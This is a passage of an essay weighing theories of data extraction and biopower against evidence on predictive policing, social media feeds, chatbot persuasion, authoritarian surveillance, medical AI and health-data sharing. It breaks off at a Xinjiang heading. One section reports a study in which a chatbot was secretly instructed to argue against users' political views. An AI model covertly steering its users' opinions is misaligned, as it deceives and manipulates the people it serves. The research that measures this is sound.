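Marxists also disagree about what companies absorb when they collect data. Colombini and Emediato, in *Technological Developments and Capitalist Subsumption*, divide the debate into two camps. When a shoe company pays a social media platform £10,000 to advertise, one camp, which includes Terranova, thinks the people who posted and clicked did unpaid work that helped create the value the platform sells. The other camp thinks data lets the platform claim a share of profit already made in the shoe factory, as a landlord does by collecting rent.

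The claim that companies absorb all of life depends heavily on whether scrolling counts as labour. If the platform collects rent, scrolling is not labour, and subsumption in Marx's sense does not apply to it. If scrolling is labour, subsumption could apply, but the same reasoning could make anything that leaves a record count as labour, including a night's sleep. The term "labour" would then no longer distinguish work from the rest of life.

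Colombini and Emediato accept that digital companies collect rents but reject the economist Cédric Durand's conclusion that these rents amount to a new feudalism, since the companies also sell services such as targeted advertising and storage. They see subsumption mainly in workers who learn to treat themselves as small businesses and who are always available, though employers pay them only for the hours they work. This account of subsumption is narrower than Hardt and Negri's and easier to check, because it ties control over life outside work to the need to earn a living.

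Nagy (2024), in *Empire and the New Times*, makes a different criticism, that Hardt and Negri neglect the abstract nature of capital's domination. The owner of the shoe workshop has to cut costs because his rivals do, and the shoemaker has to work for a wage because he has no other way to buy food. Both pressures would remain even if no one knew anything about the shoemaker. If Nagy is right, capital can dominate a life without regulating it from the inside, and data collection is one of its methods, not the basis of its power.

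Critics on the left fault Zuboff for the opposite reason. Rob Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, finds her book only "somewhat Marxish" and notes that it won praise from Barack Obama, whose government greatly expanded mass surveillance. Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism a "rogue mutation of capitalism", which suggests that a healthier capitalism could do without it. Amy Kapczynski, a legal scholar, prefers Cohen's work because Zuboff's focus on individual autonomy obscures monopoly, inequality and discrimination, and because Zuboff overlooks how much private companies owe their power to law. The history of the cookie gives Kapczynski a strong case, since technology made tracking possible but the failure of the bills in Congress left companies free to do it.

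### The colonial comparison

Anyone who studies empires has reason to resist Couldry and Mejias's comparison of data extraction to colonialism. Colonisers killed and enslaved people and drove them off their land, and nobody who opens a social media account suffers anything similar. Owners lost their fields when settlers took them, but a company that copies a record of somebody's journey leaves the journey and her memory of it intact. The geography is also different because, as Cohen notes, the most valuable data comes from wealthier consumers in developed countries.

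Couldry and Mejias answer that they are comparing the function of colonialism, not its forms or violence. This avoids the objection but weakens the claim, because many other things share that function. English landlords appropriated common land on which others depended, and historians usually call that enclosure rather than colonialism. Companies' treatment of data may resemble enclosure more closely, and Cohen herself uses the term for the secret contracts.

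The comparison works better for the reasoning used to justify taking land. European explorers treated America as *terra nullius*, land belonging to no one, because they did not recognise its inhabitants' ways of using land as ownership. Cohen finds the same assumptions in the marketing of data brokers, who describe an unlimited supply of data and mention no earlier claims on it. Intelius, one of these brokers, advertised that it gathered billions of public records a year and matched them to more than 225 million people.

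In some cases the link is historical. Cohen cites the historian Alfred McCoy, who found that the United States army tried out surveillance techniques in the Philippines, then an American colony, and brought them home around the time of the First World War. A century later, American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan took fingerprints from people who only wanted to enter a base. These people were far less able to refuse than a shopper is, and a term that covers both obscures the difference.

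### Records of almost everything

One part of the argument survives these objections. Nearly all activities now leave a record that an organisation could use. Besides phones, Cohen lists transit passes, toll transponders, thermostats, building access cards, wearable devices and licence plate readers. A missing record can also be informative, so even avoiding collection for a while can create a data point. Some American cities and states forbid employers to ask job applicants about past convictions, but an unexplained gap in someone's card payments may suggest time in prison.

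The claim that data extraction absorbs life as a whole needs much more support than this. Suppose a wristband records how its owner sleeps. The manufacturer may store the record without looking at it, or sell it to a mattress company, which sends the owner advertisements that don't change how he sleeps. Or an insurer may lower premiums for members who sleep seven hours, hoping to reduce heart disease, and some may start going to bed earlier. Only the insurer is trying to govern a vital process. To show that it succeeds, researchers would have to compare its members' sleep and health with those of similar people who were not offered the discount.

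## The case that the power of these systems is overstated

Researchers have run comparisons of that kind on policing software, social media feeds and chatbots, and several found little or no effect. Sceptics conclude that theorists have accepted vendors' claims without checking them, even though companies that sell prediction want customers to believe it works. This objection is most serious for theories that depend on the systems working well, such as Zuboff's claim that companies can modify behaviour on a large scale. It matters least for Koopman's theory, because a badly designed form can burden people even if nobody uses it to predict anything.

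### A detector that is 99 per cent accurate

Suppose the police in a city of a million people want to find 1,000 residents who are planning a violent crime. They buy a detector that flags 99 per cent of the planners and clears 99 per cent of everyone else. It flags 990 of the planners, but it also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,000 residents, which is 9,990 people. The vendor can truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy, yet only about 9 per cent of the 10,980 people flagged are planning a violent crime.

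The cause is the low base rate, meaning the small share of targets in the population. If 10,000 of the million residents were planning crimes, the same detector would flag 9,900 of them and 9,900 other people, so half of those flagged would be planning crimes. Murder and terrorism are rare, so the crimes police most want to prevent are the hardest to predict.

A list that is 9 per cent right still has some use. An officer who picked residents at random would find a planner once in a thousand tries, so the detector improves the odds about ninetyfold. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to the people on the list. Sending them all a leaflet would waste some postage, but detaining them all would lock up 9,990 innocent people.

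The base-rate objection is much weaker for the health insurer in the earlier example, because 8 in 100 of its members go into hospital every year. Illness and births are common, and so is death among the old. The objection is therefore strongest against using AI to find criminals and dissidents, and much weaker against using it to manage the ordinary events of a population's life, which were Foucault's main examples of biopower.

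### Chicago's list and Plainfield's boxes

Evaluations of older policing software support the sceptics. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) examined a pilot that the Chicago police began in 2013. The Illinois Institute of Technology built a model to estimate who was likely to become a homicide victim, using only two variables: how many of a person's co-arrestees later became homicide victims, and how many victims had been arrested with one of the person's co-arrestees. Police staff reviewed the results and put 426 people on a "Strategic Subjects List".

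Over the following year 405 people died by homicide in Chicago, and 3 of them were on the list. The model had identified people in real danger, since 0.7 per cent of those listed were killed, compared with 0.003 per cent of residents with no criminal record. But it missed more than 99 per cent of the victims, and more than 99 per cent of the people on the list were not killed.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the list changed anything by comparing people on it with similar people who were not. The police had left off some residents with high scores, so the researchers could weight a comparison group to match the listed people on age, arrest history and other traits. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group. The city's homicides did fall by about four a month after the list came in, but the researchers found similar falls when they pretended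 that it had started several months earlier, so they did not attribute the drop to the list.

The list changed how the police treated the people on it. They were about 50 per cent more likely than the comparison group to have a recorded contact with an officer, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The second figure is imprecise because it is based on only nine arrests, against five in the comparison group. The department's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. Commanders had received almost no guidance on what else to do with it, and in more than two-thirds of the management presentations that the researchers observed, nobody mentioned it.

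The developers kept improving this first version, and later reported that 29 per cent of the top 400 people on a newer list were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is far better than 0.7 per cent, but it covers a longer period and a much broader outcome than death.

Geolitica, called PredPol until 2021, predicted where crimes would happen instead of who would commit them. The news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 of the company's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, for its article *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). Each prediction consisted of a location, a type of crime and a patrol shift of just over eleven hours. The reporters counted a prediction as correct if someone reported that type of crime there during the shift. They left out the 129 locations that officers had visited, because a patrol might have deterred the crime.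 Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a success rate below 0.5 per cent, and the rate for burglary was 0.1 per cent.

Victims report fewer than half of crimes in the United States, so some predictions counted as misses were probably correct, but doubling the success rate would still leave it under 1 per cent. The rate was low in large part because Geolitica made about 80 predictions a day for a town of 54,000 people that never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day. Even if each of those 22 had matched a different prediction, 58 of the 80 would have matched no reported crime.

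Plainfield also shows how trusting a vendor's claims can lead a theorist to overstate how much a system is used. On Geolitica's website, a former Plainfield sergeant wrote that he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted boxes and loved the results. But Captain David Guarino told The Markup that he did not believe the department had used the software often, "if at all", and officials said they had never used it to direct patrols.

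A low hit rate does not show whether the software did better than a police analyst with a map, and the field trials that tested this had mixed results. Saunders and colleagues cite a study, co-written by developers of such software, in which the predictive tool identified risky places better than analysts did and reduced crime. In another trial, predictions did not reduce property crime compared with the usual mapping.

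Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. A larger company, SoundThinking, hired its engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol platform, but said it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code.

### Feeds and opinions

Zuboff's claim is about companies that want to change what people do, and social media feeds are the obvious place to test it. During the 2020 US presidential election, Andrew Guess and colleagues ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram, published in *Science* in 2023. For three months, randomly chosen volunteers saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by the platform's algorithm. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably differ from those of other users. In a companion experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from people's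 Facebook feeds and again found no detectable effect on opinions.

These results only partly support the sceptics' case. Users spent less time on the platforms without the algorithm, so it had been affecting their behaviour, and the companies sell that time to advertisers. The experiments also took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years, and a later experiment on X suggests that this matters. According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active users to a chronological or a curated feed for seven weeks. Those who switched to the curated feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions, but those who switched away from it did not move back.

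The likely reason is that people in the curated feed had started following conservative activists and kept following them after leaving it. An experiment that only tests turning the algorithm off can therefore miss its lasting effects. The 2020 studies found that turning it off made little difference to opinions, but the algorithm may have changed them earlier. Still, on X, neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off changed people's party loyalties or how much they disliked the other side.

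Feeds can affect feelings quickly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down people's feeds. Users who saw fewer of these posts reported about 5 points less anger, and those who saw more reported about 5 points more. The change in emotions was no longer detectable once the experiment ended.

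### What personal data adds to persuasion

Chatbots allow a cleaner test of whether data about a person gives power over that person, because researchers can give a chatbot the data or withhold it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation with a model that tried to change their mind. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

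The researchers personalised the conversations in several ways. They gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the effect of a conversation, and no method in any experiment added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence made a much bigger difference, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

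A chatbot that knew nothing about a person could persuade almost as well as one that had personal data about them. This is a problem for any theory that traces the power of AI to data extraction. But the persuasive effect was still large, at 8 to 10 points, and in one experiment more than a third of it remained a month later.

Earlier research on personalisation has produced conflicting results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, includes an experiment in which messages that GPT-4 tailored to up to nine personal attributes did no better on average than a good generic message. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites another in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. The most striking success in the survey came from conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories by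 about 21 per cent, an effect that lasted at least two months. The model was responding to beliefs that participants could tell it themselves, so it did not need a stored profile.

All these experiments used profiles that contained little information. A platform may hold years of a person's searches, messages and purchases, and nobody can infer what a company could do with that record from a test that used nine attributes. The experiments also measured conversations that researchers had arranged, so they provide little evidence of how often such conversations would happen otherwise.

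Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested the second point in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot resembling the commercial ones and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

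The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In votes on a proposal to pay $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion was equivalent to a shift of 1 percentage point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and the conversation to a shift of 21 points. Hidden persuasion failed mostly because it had few opportunities to work. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40 per cent still never saw a mention.

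Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which they expected opinions to be easy to change, so their result is strong evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change its users' politics. It is weaker evidence about feeds, because a feed can show anybody any subject, while a chatbot can't bring one up until the user does.

### Why errors trouble dictators

Critics of surveillance usually worry about what errors do to innocent people, but *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that errors are also a problem for the ruler. Like the border agency in the earlier example, a regime has to set a threshold, and it is harmed both when it misses opponents and when it flags other people. The table shows three invented settings for a detector like the one above, in a population with 1,000 real opponents and 999,000 other people.

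| Threshold | Opponents found | Opponents missed | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 999 | 1 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Middle | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 9% |
| High | 500 | 500 | 999 | 33% |

If the regime sets a low threshold, it harasses nearly 50,000 people who had done nothing and turns some of them into opponents, while a high threshold leaves half its real opponents free to organise. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They expect regimes to swing between the two errors, tightening controls around sensitive moments and loosening them abruptly after a backlash.

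Anastasopoulos and Lian's main case is China. Since March 2022, large platforms there have had to file details of their recommendation systems in a national registry and update them when the systems change. Beijing judges local officials on stability, which gives them reason to manipulate the figures. Citizens wear masks, use coded language and move to private chats. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the end of the "zero covid" policy as an example of the swing in policy. After nearly three years of lockdowns, protesters held up blank sheets of paper in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules.

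That example is weaker than the argument, because the protesters objected to the lockdowns, which would have been just as hard to live under if the authorities had identified every infection correctly. Anastasopoulos and Lian also go too far when they deny that more data or better engineering can make the dilemma disappear. They are strictly right, because no detector is perfect. But if accuracy rose from 99 to 99.9 per cent for both opponents and everyone else, the regime would miss 1 opponent and flag 999 other people, and many dictators could accept that.

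The way people adapt to surveillance is a more durable obstacle. *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced the abstract of a paper on what its author, Lian, calls the "digital dictator's dilemma". Using data on Chinese censorship, Lian found that AI censors became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased. Frightened people reveal less of what they think, so the software has less to learn from. Accuracy fell most during crises, when people said what they really thought. In a follow-up in the *Journal of Democracy* (October 2026), Lian adds that a ruler who can see dissent still depends on people to make arrests, and they can shirk, defect or disobey.

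### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that surveillance does help the Chinese government in practice. They matched news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with local contracts for facial recognition. Police bought more of the technology in the three months after unrest in their area. Simply comparing places with more and less facial recognition therefore can't show whether it works, because places with a lot of it will often be places that had a lot of protest.

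The researchers got round the problem by using weather, which affects how likely protests are but which the police cannot control. Weather that favours protest had a smaller effect in places where the police had already bought more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases cut the effect by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have led to eight extra protests would have led to about six. When the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no detectable difference, so the result does not simply reflect well-equipped local governments.

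The evidence has limits. In the simplest version of the analysis, the main result narrowly misses significance at the 5 per cent level, though it passes when the researchers account for population. The police chose where to install the technology, and those places may differ from others in ways the analysis cannot capture. If well-equipped police are also better at keeping protests out of the news, the effect will look larger than it is. Beraja and colleagues think this unlikely because the authorities have generally not censored reports of local unrest. They also say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's stability.

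With that caution, the study contradicts the strongest version of the sceptics' case. Facial recognition can reduce protest even when it makes mistakes and leaves the ruler with a dilemma over thresholds. The study also bears on Lian's point about enforcement, because a government that needs fewer officers on the street has fewer who might disobey. Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

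### When software can read the files

The sceptics' best evidence concerns systems that are now old. Chicago's model had two variables, and Geolitica's worked from crime reports. The journalist James Ball, who worked on the reporting of Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the US National Security Agency (NSA), argues in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that such failures may no longer be a guide to current systems. The NSA had spent billions of dollars on mass collection, and the one success it could show was catching an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball thinks the agency gathered far more than it could analyse, and that language models have removed this limit because they can read messages, posts and records in bulk and connect them.

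The data these systems need is also easier to get. US federal agencies legally buy large datasets from private companies. If someone once logged in to a delivery service with an anonymous X account, a buyer may be able to link that account to a home address. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the reporter Jason Koebler says such purchases let agencies avoid the warrants they would need to collect the data themselves. Local police track vehicles with licence plate cameras from the company Flock, and the immigration agency ICE uses software from Palantir to find people it wants to detain. Ball's most alarming pages describe AI agents that infiltrate protest groups. He presents this scenario as hypothetical, although he says all the technology for it is already in use.

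An investigator who needs an hour for each file would take about six years to check all 10,980 names, but software can read the files in an afternoon. Suppose this second check keeps 90 per cent of the real targets and dismisses 90 per cent of the others. That leaves 891 targets and 999 other people, which raises the share of targets on the list from 9 to 47 per cent. The gain depends on the second check using information that the first did not. If both rely on the same arrest records, the second will wrongly flag the same innocent people as the first.

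The strength of Ball's reply also depends on what the police want to know. It is strong when they are looking for the owner of an account or the whereabouts of a car, because the answer is already somewhere in the records and software that reads well can find it. It is much weaker when they want to know who will commit a murder next year, because the answer may not be in any record. Flock's cameras and Palantir's software are used largely for finding people and cars, while the failures in Chicago and Plainfield involved prediction.

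Governments can carry out a good deal of repression just by finding people. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems now or recently in use, including Flock's cameras, British police vans with live facial recognition, Russia's Sfera and the platform that Chinese police use in Xinjiang. They worked from public documents and reporting, so they could not measure effects. They found weak rules against misuse in both democracies and autocracies, and staff who did not carry out the human checks meant to catch errors. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, also question the assumption that AI mainly benefits autocracies.

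Ball points out that most critics of mass surveillance have argued that it does not work as intended, so they will need a different objection if it begins to work.

### Governing without accuracy

A second reply is that the errors are real but don't matter much. In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault observed that prisons failed to reform offenders, many of whom came back, and that people had complained about this almost since prisons opened. He argued that prisons nevertheless turned scattered lawbreaking into a recognisable class of delinquents whom the police could watch and use as informers. By the same reasoning, software that predicts badly may still govern the people it makes predictions about.

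Chicago fits this well. There was no detectable sign that the list saved lives, but it gave the police a new category of person. Officers now had a reason to visit people the model had picked out as likely victims, and to suspect them after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues found that the extra contact did not account for the extra arrests, which supports the department's explanation that officers had used the list to look for suspects.

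Surveillance can also work through people's beliefs about it. *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, the University of Georgia's summary of an article by Anastasopoulos, describes a "panopticon bluff", in which a regime gains when citizens wrongly think that its AI sees everything. He expects the fear to fade once people learn the AI's limits. But Bentham's prison always relied on something like a bluff, because the prisoners could not tell whether the inspector was looking. A camera that cannot recognise people can still keep them away from a protest if they believe that it can.

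This reply is weak because it can protect a theory from any evidence. If accurate and inaccurate software both demonstrate the power of AI, no evaluation could count against the theory. Rouvroy and Berns come close to this position when they say that errors do not discredit profiling, and Hardt and Negri's claim that nothing lies outside the system has the same weakness.

The claim that an AI system exercises power even when it fails at its stated purpose can be tested only if it is about a particular effect, since everything has some effect. Foucault argued that prisons produce a class of delinquents, and a historian could look for that class and fail to find it. Anyone who makes a similar argument about an AI system should say beforehand which effect to expect, then compare the people under the system with similar people who are not. Chicago's police list of people judged likely to be involved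 in shootings allowed such a test. If the people on the list had had no more contact with the police than the comparison group, the claim would have been wrong about the list.

The predictive policing software used in Plainfield made inaccurate predictions, and officers ignored them. None of the five arrests in predicted locations resulted from a prediction, and none of the 37 other police departments that The Markup asked could name an arrest that had. To argue that the software still changed residents' behaviour by frightening them, a defender of the biopower thesis would have to show that residents had heard of it. Theories of AI power need to account for cases like this one, in which an organisation bought a system and collected the data but did not govern anyone with it.

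Even when the reply succeeds, the effect may belong to a different kind of power than the theorist had in mind. The Chicago police drew up their list to keep people alive, which is the aim of biopower, but the people on it got more contact with officers and more arrests.

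## What the systems do to health, reproduction and death

Other data systems act on bodies more directly than Chicago's list did. Authorities use them to decide which scans a second doctor reads, which patients get a nurse, whom to detain and which houses to bomb. Rabinow and Rose's three elements of biopower (truth claims about life, interventions in its name, and subjectification) help distinguish these systems, because many collect similar data and differ mainly in what an authority does with it.

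### A second reader for mammograms

Sweden invites women for regular breast X-rays, and two radiologists normally read each one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this routine or to one that used AI. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each X-ray and helped them spot suspicious areas.

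Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer were correctly cleared. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12 per cent fewer. A gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41), though *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, on the cancer news site ecancer, presents it as a real reduction. The trial tested whether AI was no worse. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20 per cent higher with AI, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 18 per cent.

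The published rates imply that screening found roughly 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, and that about 82 and 93, respectively, were diagnosed between screenings. The AI group thus had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, and finding them early probably helps, but others might never have harmed the women who had them. Only longer follow-up can distinguish these cases, and the results don't include deaths.

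The saving in labour is clearer. An early analysis found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to ecancer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the rise in detection among the first 80,033 women was not quite statistically significant at that stage.

Swedish screening with AI has all three of Rabinow and Rose's elements of biopower. Doctors make claims about who is at risk, the health service acts on a whole population of women, and a woman who accepts the invitation treats herself as someone who might be ill and should check. But all three were present before the AI, which changed how the service distributes its radiologists' attention. Although the trial is strong evidence that AI can serve biopower, it does little to show that AI makes biopower new.

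### When cost stands in for need

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose who gets a place. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one widely used product gave to 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The industry estimates that software of this type scores about 200 million Americans a year.

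The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses compared with 3.8.

The software did not use race as an input. Its bias came from the outcome its developers had trained it to predict, the next year's medical costs, which are generally higher for sicker people. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poverty and distrust of doctors kept some of them from getting care. Because the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, it underestimated how ill the Black patients were.

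Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fair cut-off by replacing healthier white patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the line rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained new models on the same hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top 3 per cent when the model predicted costs, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted flare-ups of chronic illness. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 per cent Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among people with the same score.

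This system has two of the three elements. It rests on claims about who will need care, and it directs care to a population, but most patients did not know they had a score. It also supports Koopman's view of formats, because insurance records have a field for what a patient cost and none for what the patient needed. Foucault's idea of letting die fits the effect, since fewer Black patients got help even though nobody set out to refuse them.

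The maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with a given score by 84 per cent. They planned to include this change in a future version.

The law has changed less steadily. A 2024 federal rule forbids hospitals and insurers that take federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include software for assessing patients or recommending care. The legal review *SDOH Data as Health Care Data* describes the area as still in flux. The rule's text, as given in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or disability. The software in the 2019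 study did not use race as an input, so these efforts would probably have missed it, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against racial discrimination after a court struck out the parts on gender identity. The following month, HHS ended liability under a separate civil rights law, Title VI, for practices that unintentionally harm a racial group. It will still treat statistical gaps as possible evidence of intent. The bias found in the 2019 study was unintentional, so the change makes this kind of harm harder to challenge. Developers now know how to fix the problem but face less legal pressure to do so.

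### Period-tracking apps

The app Flo asks its users about their periods, ovulation and pregnancies, and predicts what their bodies will do next. It has the first element because it makes claims about how cycles work, and the third because its users learn to see their moods and symptoms in those terms. The second is more doubtful. Flo advises millions of women for the sake of their health, but each signs up individually, and the company sells a service rather than trying to change any rate in a population.

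The app also contained code from other companies. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Federal Jury Finds Against Meta for Collecting Data from Flo Health* (2025), users sued, alleging that Flo had promised to keep their answers private but gave Meta, Google and the analytics firm Flurry access to them. Meta was the only defendant that had not settled by the time the trial ended. On 1 August 2025 a jury in San Francisco found that Meta had broken a California wiretapping law from the 1960s.

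Meta argued that it had not eavesdropped on anybody because Flo had chosen to create and send the data, according to MLex's *Meta moves to overturn US jury verdict* (2025). Judge James Donato upheld the verdict and, The Record reports, called Meta's claim that women had consented "rank speculation". The law sets a penalty of $5,000 for each violation, and Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) put the number of possible claimants at 1.6 million. At one violation each, the penalties would total $8 billion. The settlements with Google, Flo and Flurry total $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc* by Labaton Keller Sucharow, the users' lawyers.

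Meta's business is advertising, and nothing in the case suggests it wanted to influence anyone's fertility. Advertisers value knowing about a pregnancy because expectant parents buy a lot. Zuboff's and Cohen's accounts of data extraction describe this well, and the concept of biopower adds little to them, even though the data are very intimate.

The same answers could matter much more to a prosecutor. In June 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and many states then banned it. Journalists and campaigners warned women to delete period trackers, because a missed period followed by a normal one might suggest an abortion. But the best-known investigations have relied on other records. In Nebraska, police obtained a warrant for Facebook messages in which a mother and her 17-year-old daughter discussed abortion pills, and both went to jail in 2023. They had acted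 before the Supreme Court's decision, when an older state limit applied.

In May 2025, a sheriff's office in Texas searched Flock's national network of licence plate cameras for a woman and gave an abortion as the reason, the news site 404 Media reported. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety. Documents later obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that officers had opened a death investigation into the fetus.

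Most such cases start with a report from a health worker or an acquaintance. If/When/How, an American legal organisation, studied 61 cases between 2000 and 2020 in which the authorities investigated or arrested someone over a self-managed abortion. Health workers had reported 39 per cent of them, and acquaintances 26 per cent. The evidence doesn't suggest that prosecutors find women by searching apps, but period data could still strengthen a case that begins with a report from a nurse or former partner.

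States can also use menstrual data without any app. In 2019 Missouri's health director testified that his department had kept a spreadsheet of Planned Parenthood patients, including the dates of their last periods, to find women whose abortions had failed. The department presented this as a patient safety measure during a dispute over whether the state's last abortion clinic could keep its licence.

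Abortion bans mix the forms of power that Foucault separated. A ban forbids an act and punishes people for it, as a sovereign's law does. Its supporters say it protects unborn life, and it may alter the birth rate, one of Foucault's first examples of a biopolitical concern. But police who search messages or number plates are trying to prove that someone broke a law, and they would use the same methods in a theft case. Sovereign power therefore describes the investigations better, even if biopower helps explain why states care about pregnancy.

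### How a power that fosters life can kill

Foucault saw that, in his own account, a power meant to make people live seems to have no reason to kill, yet the states that developed it also fought the bloodiest wars in history. In the last lecture of his 1976 course, *Society Must Be Defended*, he argued that racism resolves this puzzle in two steps.

Racism first divides a population that biopower had treated as a single whole. It sorts people into kinds and ranks them, which introduces "the break between what must live and what must die". It then ties one side's death to the other side's health. Soldiers have always been able to say that they must kill their enemies to survive. In the racist version, the enemy is seen as a biological danger inside or outside the population, and getting rid of people considered inferior or abnormal is supposed to make life in general stronger and purer.

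Foucault thought this reasoning first developed with colonisation and later governed how states thought about criminals, the mentally ill and foreign enemies. By killing he meant execution and war, but also exposing people to death, raising the risk of death for some, and expelling people.

This wide meaning matters for data systems, which seldom kill anyone directly, but it applies only if the second step is present. The American hospital software put Black patients at greater risk, but its makers did not think anyone gained from the patients' illness. Foucault's account of racism therefore fits that case poorly, though other histories of racism explain why spending on these patients' care was low to begin with.

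### Medicaid records and deportation

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, records who its members are, where they live and what treatment they receive so it can pay for their care. Immigrants without legal status cannot join the ordinary programme, but hospitals can bill it for their emergency care, including births, and some states cover them with their own money. For years the government encouraged immigrant families to apply by promising not to use their applications to deport anyone. A 2013 memo from the immigration agency ICE set out that policy.

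In June 2025 the Associated Press reported that health officials had given data on Medicaid members in California, Illinois, Washington state and Washington, D.C. to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. A month later the AP reported an agreement to let ICE search the records of all 79 million members, including home addresses and ethnicity. Twenty states had already sued, and in August federal judge Vince Chhabria temporarily stopped ICE from using those states' data for deportations.

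He partly reversed course at the end of December. From January 2026, ICE could use basic details such as addresses, phone numbers and immigration status to look for people in the country unlawfully. In the states that had sued, he continued to bar the sharing of health records and of data on citizens and lawful permanent residents. Also in January, 404 Media described ELITE, a tool that the software company Palantir built for ICE. It maps possible deportation targets, with a file on each person and a score for how likely the address is to be right. Its sources include addresses from the health department.

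The score estimates whether someone lives at a certain house. It doesn't estimate anything about their health. Medicaid has at least the first two of Rabinow and Rose's elements of biopower, but ICE's use of Medicaid records has none. ICE uses the addresses to deport people, which is an old form of sovereign power.

The systems affect bodies indirectly, and researchers have less evidence about these effects. A woman who fears that going to a hospital will help ICE find her may give birth outside a hospital or put off treatment. This would expose her to a higher risk of death in Foucault's sense. One can at least argue that his second step also applies, because some politicians describe immigrants as a source of disease and crime. Officials who defend the data sharing give other reasons, mainly that the law allows it and that public money should not go to people without legal status.

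The case also shows that a data system's purpose doesn't reliably predict how it will be used. A programme that pays for births already had these families' addresses, so nobody had to build a new surveillance system to reach them.

### Xinjiang

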